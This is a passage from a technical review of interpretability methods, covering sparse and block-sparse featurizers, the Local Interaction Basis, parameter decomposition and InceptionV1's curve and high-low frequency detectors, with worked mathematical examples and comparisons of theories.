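The estimate of three dimensions per feature depends partly on the measure used. Blocks had an average stable rank of about three, even when each had 16 dimensions available, but stable rank gives little weight to weaker dimensions. By effective rank, which gives them more weight, the vanilla and Grassmannian versions used about ten of the 16.

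Single blocks detected ImageNet categories better than single SAE directions did. The comparison somewhat favoured blocks, because the researchers could choose the best direction within each block for each category. The blocks' activation maps were also smoother, by a factor of about five in one setting with four-dimensional blocks.

A more specific test used computer-generated images of 12 objects, with the sun at different heights and angles. Among the blocks whose activity varied with the lighting, one tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another tracked the amount of shadow it cast. Both did so for all 12 objects, so they were not tied to a particular shape. In InceptionV1, the same approach also produced a single block for curves of every orientation.

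Blocks trained on SDXL, a diffusion model that generates images from text, included some related to pretzels, hats and coffee. Changing the activations in a block across its normal range of values smoothly changed the appearance of the generated object. This shows that the subspaces affect the output, which reconstruction alone cannot establish. But many overlapping subspaces could have similar effects, so the result does not show that these blocks are the units SDXL uses.

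### Why reconstruction cannot choose the basis

Each method returns the kind of unit that it assumes.

| Method | Assumption about the activations | Units |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each belongs to one cluster | Cluster centres |
| Principal component analysis | They vary along perpendicular, uncorrelated axes | Ordered axes |
| NMF | They are sums of non-negative parts | Non-negative directions |
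| SAE | A few directions are active | Single directions |
| Block-Sparse Featurizer | A few subspaces are active | Small subspaces |
| Sum of convex regions | Each is a sum of weighted averages of landmarks | Landmarks and regions |

Many of these descriptions can fit the same data. On the circle, k-means with eight centres and an SAE with eight directions, one active at a time, each account for about 95% of the variance. Two principal components or one two-dimensional block account for all of it. Depending on the method, one would report eight features, two features or one. We cannot tell from any of these scores whether later layers use the angle as a whole or respond separately to parts of the circle.

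If features derived for a hidden layer by assuming sparsity match the directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the match could arise because both methods looked for sparse directions in similar data, even if the network itself computes with larger subspaces. A stronger test would also check the derived features against evidence that doesn't depend on the sparsity assumption, such as the weights applied to the layer's output or the effect of changing its activations.

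## Choosing a basis by its effect on the network's output

Sparse autoencoders and block methods aim for a compact description of a layer's activations, so they count all the variation in those activations, including variation that has no effect on later layers. Suppose a layer's activations have variance 9 along one direction and variance 1 along another, and the next layer responds only to the second. Principal component analysis ranks the first direction higher, even though the next layer doesn't respond to it, because dropping it raises the reconstruction error nine times as much as dropping the second. An alternative is to judge each direction by how much the network's output changes when the activations or weights move along it.

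### Free directions in the weights

Many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, a property called degeneracy. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose describing a network in a way that does not depend on which of these settings it has.

If a neuron computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ from two inputs that are equal for every training image, its output on those images depends only on w₁ + w₂, so raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 has no effect. Weights can also change without affecting the network's output on the training images if later layers respond only to the sum of two neurons, or if two ReLU units are active on exactly the same images.

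The training loss is not quite the right test of whether a change is free, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare outputs directly. If θ* is the trained network's weights and θ is an altered version, the behavioural loss is

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ_x ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

Now let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose behavioural loss is below a tolerance ε. The effective number of parameters is

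N_eff(ε) = 2 d log V / d log ε.

If the loss for a single weight grows with the square of the change, V is proportional to √ε and the count is 1. The count is 0 for a free weight, because V does not depend on ε. The count can also change with the tolerance ε. If the loss is 0.0001w² + w⁴, the weight counts as half a parameter when ε is far above 10⁻⁸ and as one parameter when ε is far below it. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem.

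### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this idea into a method for choosing directions in activation space. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than neurons, so it does not allow for superposition. It transforms a layer's activations f into

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U H f.

H first subtracts the mean, U then rotates the activations onto their principal components, and D^(−1/2) scales each component to variance 1. Components with almost no variance are dropped. These steps whiten the activations but leave a further rotation undetermined.

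The next layer determines the rotation. Let J(x) be the matrix of rates at which the next layer's features change with each whitened coordinate for input x. The rows of V are the eigenvectors of

M = (1/n) Σ_x J(x)ᵀJ(x),

and Λ contains the eigenvalues. M is the AGOP, calculated for the next layer's features instead of the network's output. The method drops directions with eigenvalues near zero, because the next layer ignores them, and scales the others by their influence. It starts at the last layer and works backwards.

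For example, suppose the whitened coordinates are p and q, and the next layer's features are 3p + 3q and p − q. Each feature depends on both coordinates, which makes four interactions. The eigenvectors of M point along p + q and p − q, with eigenvalues 18 and 2. If these directions are used as the coordinates, each feature depends on only one of them, which makes two interactions. In a nonlinear network, J changes with the input, so one rotation has to be used for all inputs. The researchers have not proved that their rotation gives the fewest interactions.

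### Tests against principal components

The simplest test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks usually solve the task with waves of a few frequencies, so researchers can check whether each direction represents a single frequency. In the middle layer, they found about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components of the five networks, and three in the Local Interaction Basis. But the directions in the Local Interaction Basis were not clearly easier to interpret, because in four of the networks the two bases had almost the same number of single-frequency directions.

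Bushnaq and colleagues counted the interactions that matter by removing as many as they could, weakest first, while keeping accuracy above 99.9%. The new basis needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five networks, but it needed fewer across the following layers in only three.

The results were better on CIFAR-10, where the researchers trained five fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. In every layer of every network, the new basis needed fewer interactions than principal components did. In the network they examined most closely, keeping 25 interactions between each pair of layers preserved nearly all its accuracy.

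The method also found one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas this distinction was spread over several principal components. In the last hidden layer, this direction alone ranked a random animal above a random vehicle 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the whole network. Setting the activation along this direction to its average for the correct group (animals or vehicles) raised accuracy over the ten categories from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports the interpretation, although the intervention also gave the network part of the right answer.

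These networks are far from modern image classifiers. Their accuracy was 46.6–48.4%, not much above the 41% that logistic regression achieves on the pixels. The researchers expected them to rely more on hue and brightness than on shapes, and they did not adapt the method to convolutional networks.

The method helped little on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but principal components gave very similar results. Most of the other directions the researchers examined were hard to interpret. The new basis needed fewer interactions in some layers, but the differences were small and noisy. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, it consistently needed fewer interactions in the main layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that language models have more features than neurons, which would violate the method's main assumption.

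### Directions that matter for only a few inputs

Averages over a dataset can also hide computation that only a few inputs need. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by ranking directions in the weights by the average curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change.

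For a weight matrix, they calculated the eigenvectors v_j of the covariance of its inputs, with eigenvalues μ_j, and the eigenvectors u_i of the covariance of the loss gradients at its outputs, with eigenvalues λ_i. The loss's curvature along the matrix u_i v_jᵀ is approximately λ_i μ_j, which is large if the inputs are often strong along v_j and the loss is sensitive to changes in the outputs along u_i.

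One test used vision transformers trained on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images, which the networks had to memorise. In the last layer, activations along the top 10% of input directions, ranked by curvature, were more than twice as strong for ordinary images as for memorised ones. The singular vectors of the weights showed no such pattern. However, the input directions were the principal components of the activations (without subtracting the mean), and the curvature only determined their order. The result therefore supports curvature as a measure of importance more than as a way to find directions.

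A weight direction that stores one memorised image can have a large effect on that image but almost none on average across images. In language models, removing low-curvature directions reduced word-for-word recitation of training text, but it also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. So low-curvature directions can be used in computation, which is a reason to judge a direction's importance separately for each input.

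### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition makes that judgement for parts of the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each the size of the whole set of weights θ*. Their objective has three terms:

- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between θ* and Σ_c P_c. It makes the components add up to the original weights.
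- **Minimality** is the difference between the original network's output and the output from only the k components with the most influence on the current input.
- **Simplicity** is the sum of |s|^p over the singular values s of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1. It favours matrices of low rank, which read and write few directions.

In the earlier example, two neurons represent fur, wheels and water. If the layer's three inputs are the strengths of these features, the columns of its weight matrix are their three directions. A good decomposition has three components, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. For an image with only fur, only the fur component affects the layer's output, because the other two multiply inputs of zero. There can be more components than neurons, so the method allows for superposition.

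The method recovered the known parts of several toy networks. But Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that developed both this method and the Local Interaction Basis, reported that it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some parts together. Users also have to choose k in advance, usually without knowing the right value.

**Random removal.** Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced k with a learned estimate of importance. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces U_c V_cᵀ, where V_c is the direction that a piece reads and U_c is the direction that it writes. A small auxiliary network estimates each piece's importance g_c(x), between 0 and 1. Training then replaces the weights with

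W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

and r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The objective penalises changes in the network's output and the total of g_c^p, and it keeps the faithfulness term.

Random removal prevents the pieces from being a lookup table unrelated to the network's computation. Without it, one could invent a separate piece for every training image that reproduces the right output on its own, and label all the others unimportant for that image. With random removal, many of those other pieces stay partly active and make the output wrong.

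The recovered components matched the true directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 on toy networks with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10 dimensions. In another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the earlier method split the output matrix into about 100 components, while the later one treated it as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a poor choice of k. Their own method also split the matrix into about 100 components when they set the importance penalty too high.

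### Results from language models

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They added removals that an adversary chose to damage the output as much as possible, and a penalty on pieces that are important too often. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at any position in a text. Allowing up to four times as many pieces did not increase the number used, whereas the sparse dictionaries they compared with it kept growing.

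With just the important pieces, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. The decomposition withstood 20 steps of adversarial search reasonably well but failed completely after 160. Full robustness may not be desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that never matter in practice.

The removal test matters because a small set of features can reproduce an output while leaving out much of the computation behind it. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", six pieces were enough to predict "her" when the researchers switched off everything else. When an adversary could switch some of the other pieces back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A more robust description needed 150 pieces.

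It is unclear how well the weights determine the pieces. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that the best matches between two full decompositions of this model had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.51 for the reading directions. This is close to the 0.5 for sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, though the models and methods differ. Agreement was better when they decomposed only the parts that process two chosen prompts. They warn that if a network does the same job in two ways, a decomposition may miss one of them.

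In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the approach from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five text examples, four of which activated the same piece of the matrix. It scored 0.20, no better than chance, although the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had called the approach more or less ready for larger models. It scored 0.62 when the pieces came from their own method, which ties each piece to a sparse feature of the activations. They argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions, but their method brings back the sparsity assumption of sparse autoencoders.

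*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the more general doubt that a learned decomposition may reflect the objective it was trained on rather than the model's computation. Even the simplicity term is a proxy, because there is no principled general measure of how simple a computation is.

None of these parameter decomposition results comes from a vision model, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists vision models among the domains still to be tried. The vision evidence for choosing a basis by its effect on the output comes mainly from the small CIFAR-10 networks and the vision transformers with memorised labels, none of which is convolutional.

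### Whether one basis serves a whole layer

Sparse autoencoders, block methods and the Local Interaction Basis all describe a layer with a single set of features. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on most of these methods, doubts that one set is enough. A layer's activations feed many circuits (groups of weights that each carry out part of the computation), and different circuits may divide the same activations into different features.

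In his example, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. The direction for "elephant" is a weighted sum of the attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which they also use for houses.

We can write the activations as a sum of animal features or as a sum of attribute features, but adding the two sums gives twice the activations. Halving all the coefficients corrects the total, but then they no longer equal the values the circuits take as input. If we use only attributes, we need 50 connections to describe the elephant circuit, and if we use only animals, we need 1,000 to describe the size circuit.

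Critics reply that the attributes are the real features in this example, and that "elephant" is just a common combination of them. They argue that a model that really had the concept could represent an elephant with any attributes, such as a tiny pink one, and would need a separate direction for "elephant". An ordinary dictionary could then contain both the attributes and "elephant" as features. Bushnaq answers that the elephant circuit exists either way, and would be very hard to recognise from a list of attributes.

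Bushnaq's view would gain support if two groups of circuits read the same subspace along different directions, both groups affected the output, and describing either group in the other's directions took many more connections. A single dictionary that described every circuit reading a layer with only a few connections each would count against his view. Parameter decomposition is well suited to this test because it finds the directions that each piece of the network reads without requiring those directions to add up to the activations.

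Existing results do not settle the question. The Local Interaction Basis may have failed on language models because of superposition, which a larger shared dictionary could handle. In DINOv2, classification, segmentation and depth estimation drew on different parts of one dictionary, which is compatible with a shared basis. Braun and colleagues found that attention heads involved in attending to the previous word mostly read from subspaces that overlap no more than random ones, which is also compatible with a shared basis. However, the disagreement is about circuits that read the same subspace.

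The same situation could arise in an image classifier if some later units read dog breeds from a subspace of a layer while others read fur length and ear shape from it. A theory that derived one set of directions for that layer would describe some circuits well and others badly. To describe them all, it would have to predict which directions each circuit reads, so it would need to account for the later layers as well as the images.

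## Curve detectors as a test of derived features

Researchers have tested most of these theories only on first-layer filters, small networks or artificial data. InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, offers a harder test because researchers have examined the neurons in its early layers one at a time. They know most about the neurons that respond to curves. A theory that applies beyond the first layer should explain why these neurons exist, why they come in rotated copies and how their responses change as a curve turns.

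### The first five layers of InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Circuits project, which set out to learn what individual neurons respond to and how the weights between them produce those responses. The project's researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families that respond to similar patterns.

| Layer | Examples of what its neurons respond to |
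|---|---|
| First | Gabor-like stripes, colour contrasts |
| Second | Stripes regardless of their exact position, colour contrasts |
| Third | Single lines (about a quarter of the neurons), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| Fourth | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour, changes in the fineness of texture |
| Fifth | Curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, parted fur, eyes and very small heads |

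The second layer already has neurons like the complex cells of V1. Gabor filters in the first layer usually come in pairs, one the negative of the other. If a is the first filter's response before the nonlinearity, a second-layer neuron that adds the pair's outputs computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|, which is the same whichever side of an edge is dark.

The researchers described their families as ad hoc and spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from the same period, Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of early vision and about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. The survey also used the neuron axes as its feature basis and relied on human judgement, so it is mainly a catalogue of features that people can interpret.

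### How researchers identified the curve detectors

Ten neurons in the fifth layer respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. A straight line looks the same after a 180° turn, but an arch turned upside down is a different curve, so curve orientations span the full 360°.

The researchers first adjusted images, starting from random noise, to make each neuron respond as strongly as possible. The results were always curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This shows that curves cause the response, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

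To see how the neurons respond to photographs, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images for one neuron without seeing its activations. Images that activated it strongly nearly always contained a curve at the right angle. But the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of the weak cases. When the researchers weighted each case by the strength of the activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the rest were probably labelling errors, since a closer look revealed faint curves in many of these images.

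In more controlled tests with drawings, simple curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, across a wide range of radii and regardless of colour. Straight lines and sharp corners produced weaker activations. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded while the response of the next neuron in the family grew. However, the ten neurons covered the circle of orientations unevenly, with two large gaps. Tiny changes in a drawing's angle or curvature could also change a response by several standard deviations.

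### Reading the weights and rewriting them by hand

The fifth-layer curve detectors receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the fourth layer. The weights from a simpler curve detector to a fifth-layer detector of the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid. Olah and colleagues found positive weights along a curve in this grid, with small negative or zero weights around them. The fifth-layer detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the larger one. Simpler curve detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same places. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the fifth-layer detector's preferred orientation.

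The earlier stages work in a similar way. Gabor filters feed rough line detectors, which feed cleaner line detectors and the simpler curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building the sequence from scratch. They wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, using the principles they had found instead of copying the trained values. The artificial detectors approximated the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to colour and texture.

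The researchers also replaced the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, the circuit has around 50,000 parameters and the replacement "(mostly)" recovered the network's original performance. One of the listed problems is how much performance better hand-written detectors could recover, for instance by handling colour.

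The hand-written circuit is good evidence that the researchers understood the main steps of the computation, but it is not a derivation, because they knew which neurons they wanted to reproduce.

### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors are easy to predict, and neuroscientists had already found cells that respond to curves. The survey also found neurons the researchers had not expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. Each responds to a limited range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle.

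The researchers factorised the weights leading into these neurons and found the same two groups of inputs each time. One group responds to fine texture at any angle and the other to coarse texture at any angle. If H and L are the responses of the two groups, a detector for fine texture on the left computes roughly

ReLU( H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left ).

The other detectors use the same two inputs with the spatial pattern rotated.

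No single linear filter on the pixels can compare how fine the texture is in different places, because reversing light and dark leaves the fineness unchanged but flips the sign of any linear response. The comparison needs at least two stages, one to measure the amount of fine and coarse texture at each place and another to compare places. A theory that covers only the first layer therefore cannot predict neurons that make this comparison. A theory of later layers has to derive both stages.

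The detectors seem to help find object boundaries, since a sharp object in a photograph often stands against a blurred background. Of the twenty fifth-layer neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries. These neurons mostly ignore which side has the finer texture.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In three of the networks other than InceptionV1, factorising the weights again gave one fine and one coarse component. An AlexNet trained on scenes instead of ImageNet also had possible examples of these neurons. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for shared features anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically. Even so, a feature that recurs at similar depths in different architectures is a reasonable target for a theory that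 derives features from photographs and a shared task.

### From ten neurons to one subspace

Researchers have changed their description of the curve detectors twice as they tried other feature bases. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. In the fifth, Gorton used only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where curve detectors are concentrated. Some of the learned directions closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at angles between those the known neurons detect.

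The fifth layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's autoencoder described one of them mainly with three directions, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the third direction fell and those of the other two rose. This fits the suspicion that the third direction was an error of the autoencoder. The choice of penalty therefore affected how clearly the autoencoder separated the two curves.

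Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples instead of a systematic count. In a later experiment on all the layer's branches, many features were spread across several branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch would miss part of them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch.

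In June 2026, Fel and colleagues replaced the separate directions with a single block of 16 dimensions, using one of the block-sparse methods from *Structuring Sparsity*. The block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution to the activations moved around a closed loop.

They divided the variation along this loop into Fourier harmonics, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first harmonic repeats every 360°, the second every 180° and the third every 120°. The table gives each harmonic's percentage of the variance, leaving out the constant part of the response.

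| Response | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's response before the block method | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| The block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null baseline: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Any function of an angle can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding some variance in the second and third is not surprising by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore built a baseline by keeping only the first harmonic of the block's input and replacing everything else with random noise of the same total strength. They passed this through the same block at 1,800 orientations. The real second and third harmonics were 470 and 314 times as strong as those in the baseline. With only the first harmonic as input, the higher harmonics were exactly zero, so the block did not create them.

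This rules out noise, but noise is a weak baseline. The noise took an unrelated value at each of the 1,800 angles, which spread its variance over hundreds of harmonics. A real neuron's response changes more or less smoothly with angle, and smooth responses have most of their variance in the first few harmonics. The second and third harmonics could therefore be just a consequence of ordinary, bump-shaped responses.

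*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) interprets the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. The second harmonic would explain why some curve neurons' responses repeat every 180°. A mixture such as cos θ + cos 2θ, which equals 2 at 0°, −1 at 90° and 0 at 180°, does produce a weak response to the opposite curve, and curve detectors in the third and fourth layers have a secondary response of this kind. The third harmonic is a less natural fit for this interpretation, because a curve turned by 120° does not look like the original. It may just narrow the response to one orientation.

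Fel and colleagues also argue that the many curve features come from the method used to find them, not from the network. This is plausible for Gorton's autoencoder features, since a sparse code can cover a circle with many separate directions, but it does not explain the ten neurons. InceptionV1 was not trained to find a sparse code, and it applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The weights in the hand-written circuit also connect detectors of particular orientations. A single subspace may be the shortest description of the activations while the ten neurons remain part of how the network computes them.

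### What rotational symmetry implies

The harmonics can be partly derived without training a network. Take eight curves that differ only in orientation, at steps of 45°, and let r₀ to r₇ be the lists of activations they produce. The similarity of two responses is their dot product, K_ij = r_i · r_j. Now assume that this similarity depends only on the angle between the two curves. It then has just five possible values: c₀ for a curve with itself, and c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ for curves 45°, 90°, 135° and 180° apart. The first two rows of the matrix K are

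(c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₃, c₂, c₁) and (c₁, c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₃, c₂).

Each row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. A matrix of this form is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, multiply K by the wave v_j = cos(45°kj), where k is the number of cycles per turn. The two orientations that lie m steps on either side of j have the same similarity c_m, and their entries add up to

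cos(45°k(j − m)) + cos(45°k(j + m)) = 2 cos(45°km) cos(45°kj).

Every such pair gives a multiple of the original entry v_j. The curve itself and the opposite curve do too, so the whole product is λ_k v_j, with

λ_k = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(45°k) + 2c₂ cos(90°k) + 2c₃ cos(135°k) + c₄ cos(180°k).

The same steps work for sines. Harmonics 1, 2 and 3 each have a cosine and a sine, and harmonics 0 and 4 have one wave each, which makes eight eigenvectors. The same argument showed that the principal components of photographs are waves, but it used shifts across the image instead of rotations. The result is exact for rotations because a circle has no borders.

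The table shows percentages for two invented cases. Neurons in the first respond to a broad range of angles, with similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0, and those in the second to a narrow range, with similarities of 1, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. The percentages leave out harmonic 0, the constant part, and count both waves of harmonics 1 to 3.

| Harmonic | Eigenvalue | Broad: eigenvalue | Broad: share | Narrow: eigenvalue | Narrow: share |
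|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c₀ + 2c₁ + 2c₂ + 2c₃ + c₄ | 2.40 | – | 1.60 | – |
| 1 | c₀ + √2c₁ − √2c₃ − c₄ | 1.85 | 66% | 1.42 | 45% |
| 2 | c₀ − 2c₂ + c₄ | 0.80 | 29% | 1.00 | 31% |
| 3 | c₀ − √2c₁ + √2c₃ − c₄ | 0.15 | 5% | 0.58 | 18% |
| 4 | c₀ − 2c₁ + 2c₂ − 2c₃ + c₄ | 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 6% |

Narrower responses move variance into the higher harmonics. The narrow case is fairly close to InceptionV1's own response, even though its only assumption is that curves 45° apart produce somewhat similar activations. This is further reason to think the higher harmonics need no special explanation.

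Each unit-length eigenvector v of K, with eigenvalue λ, corresponds to the direction Σ_j v_j r_j / √λ in activation space, and the response to curve j has coordinate √λ v_j along it. The cosine and sine of harmonic k define a plane. By symmetry, the response should go around a circle in that plane k times as the curve makes one full turn. The two waves have the same eigenvalue, so the rotational ambiguity remains within each plane.

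Fel and colleagues found loops that wind the predicted number of times, but this part of the prediction could not have failed, because any closed loop can be divided into harmonics and the k-th harmonic always goes around k times. The symmetry also implies that the loops should be circles rather than ellipses, and that the planes of different harmonics should be at right angles. These two properties could fail to hold, so measuring them would test the prediction.

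The similarity matrix for InceptionV1's curve neurons is unlikely to be exactly circulant. A square grid of pixels is unchanged only by turns of 90°, most photographs are taken upright, and the ten curve neurons have gaps between their preferred orientations. If the images, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights were the same at every orientation, the matrix would be circulant on average over many training runs, though a single network could still differ from that average.

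The symmetry does not determine the strengths of the harmonics, because these depend on the values c₀ to c₄. The strengths and the similarities contain the same information. Multiplying the strength of each harmonic k in the block by the cosine of k times the angle between two curves, then adding the results, gives the average similarity of the two responses after subtracting the mean. From the first four percentages, this is about 0.26 for curves 45° apart, −0.11 at 90° and −0.45 at 180°. Predicting the figures of 59, 18 and 12% therefore means predicting how selective the network's responses are, which the symmetry argument does not do.

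The argument also uses nothing specific to curves. The same steps would give the same waves for edges, high-low frequency detectors or any other pattern that can be rotated. One must already know that the network represents a pattern before applying the argument to it.

### How the theories do on this case

The table compares the theories on four observations: edge filters, curve detectors, rotated copies of each, and high-low frequency detectors. "Silent" means that the theory makes no prediction. "Untested" means that it could make one, but nobody has compared it with these neurons.

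| Theory | Edges | Curves | Rotated copies | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening and principal components of pixels | Permitted but not selected | No | Waves at all angles | No |
| Sparse coding of pixels | Yes | In very large or convolutional dictionaries | Yes | No |
| Energy-profile formula | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Single-neuron theory of locality | Local but not oriented | Silent | Silent | Silent |
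| AGOP ansatz and Features at Convergence Theorem | Need the trained network | Need the trained network | Need the trained network | Need the trained network |
| Neural Low-Degree Filtering | Edge-like, perhaps only waves | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Independent components of complex-cell outputs | Built in | Found straight contours | Built in | Untested |
| Principal components in every layer | Built in | Untested | Partly built in | Untested |
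| Rotational symmetry | Silent | Silent | Form of the harmonics | Form of the harmonics |

The theories of denoising networks are missing from the table because they mostly describe a network's output, and InceptionV1 is a classifier.

Sparse coding does best, and it is the only one of these theories that has produced both edges and curves from photographs. But it matches InceptionV1 only loosely. Convolutional sparse coding produces curves in its first set of elements, whereas InceptionV1 has only stripes and colour contrasts in its first layer and tiny curves in its third. A curved dictionary element is also a fixed pattern of light and dark, so reversing the contrast of an image reverses the sign of the element's coefficient. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to a curve whatever its brightness or colour. The network builds up this invariance over several layers, and sparse coding has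 not predicted it.

The easiest observation to explain is that the detectors come in rotated copies. If a pattern is useful at one angle and photographs contain it at others, a theory that predicts a detector for one angle will usually predict detectors for more. None of the theories predicts that the fifth layer has ten curve detectors, or where the gaps between their orientations fall.

High-low frequency detectors separate the theories more clearly, because no account that consists of one linear layer can explain them. Two of the layered methods could produce a similar feature. In the network that Passi, Robinson and Bonner calculated from principal components, one channel could measure the difference between fine and coarse texture, and a wavelet in the next layer could detect where that difference changes. Researchers found the same division into texture and spatial pattern in InceptionV1's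 weights. The method discards the sign of each wavelet response, so the feature would respond the same way whichever side is finer, as the boundary detectors do. The other method, Neural Low-Degree Filtering, could produce a similar feature if changes in texture help to predict the labels.

Either method could be run on ImageNet photographs, and the resulting features could then be tested on the drawings that the Circuits researchers used, which show curves at every angle and textures that are finer on one side than the other. If the features responded like the known neurons, the method would have predicted features beyond the first layer without using the trained network. The timing of learning would provide another test. *200 COP in MI* proposes saving InceptionV1 repeatedly during training to see whether the curve detectors form suddenly. Classifiers learn from pairwise correlations first,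 so the detectors should appear only after the network has begun to use higher-order structure.
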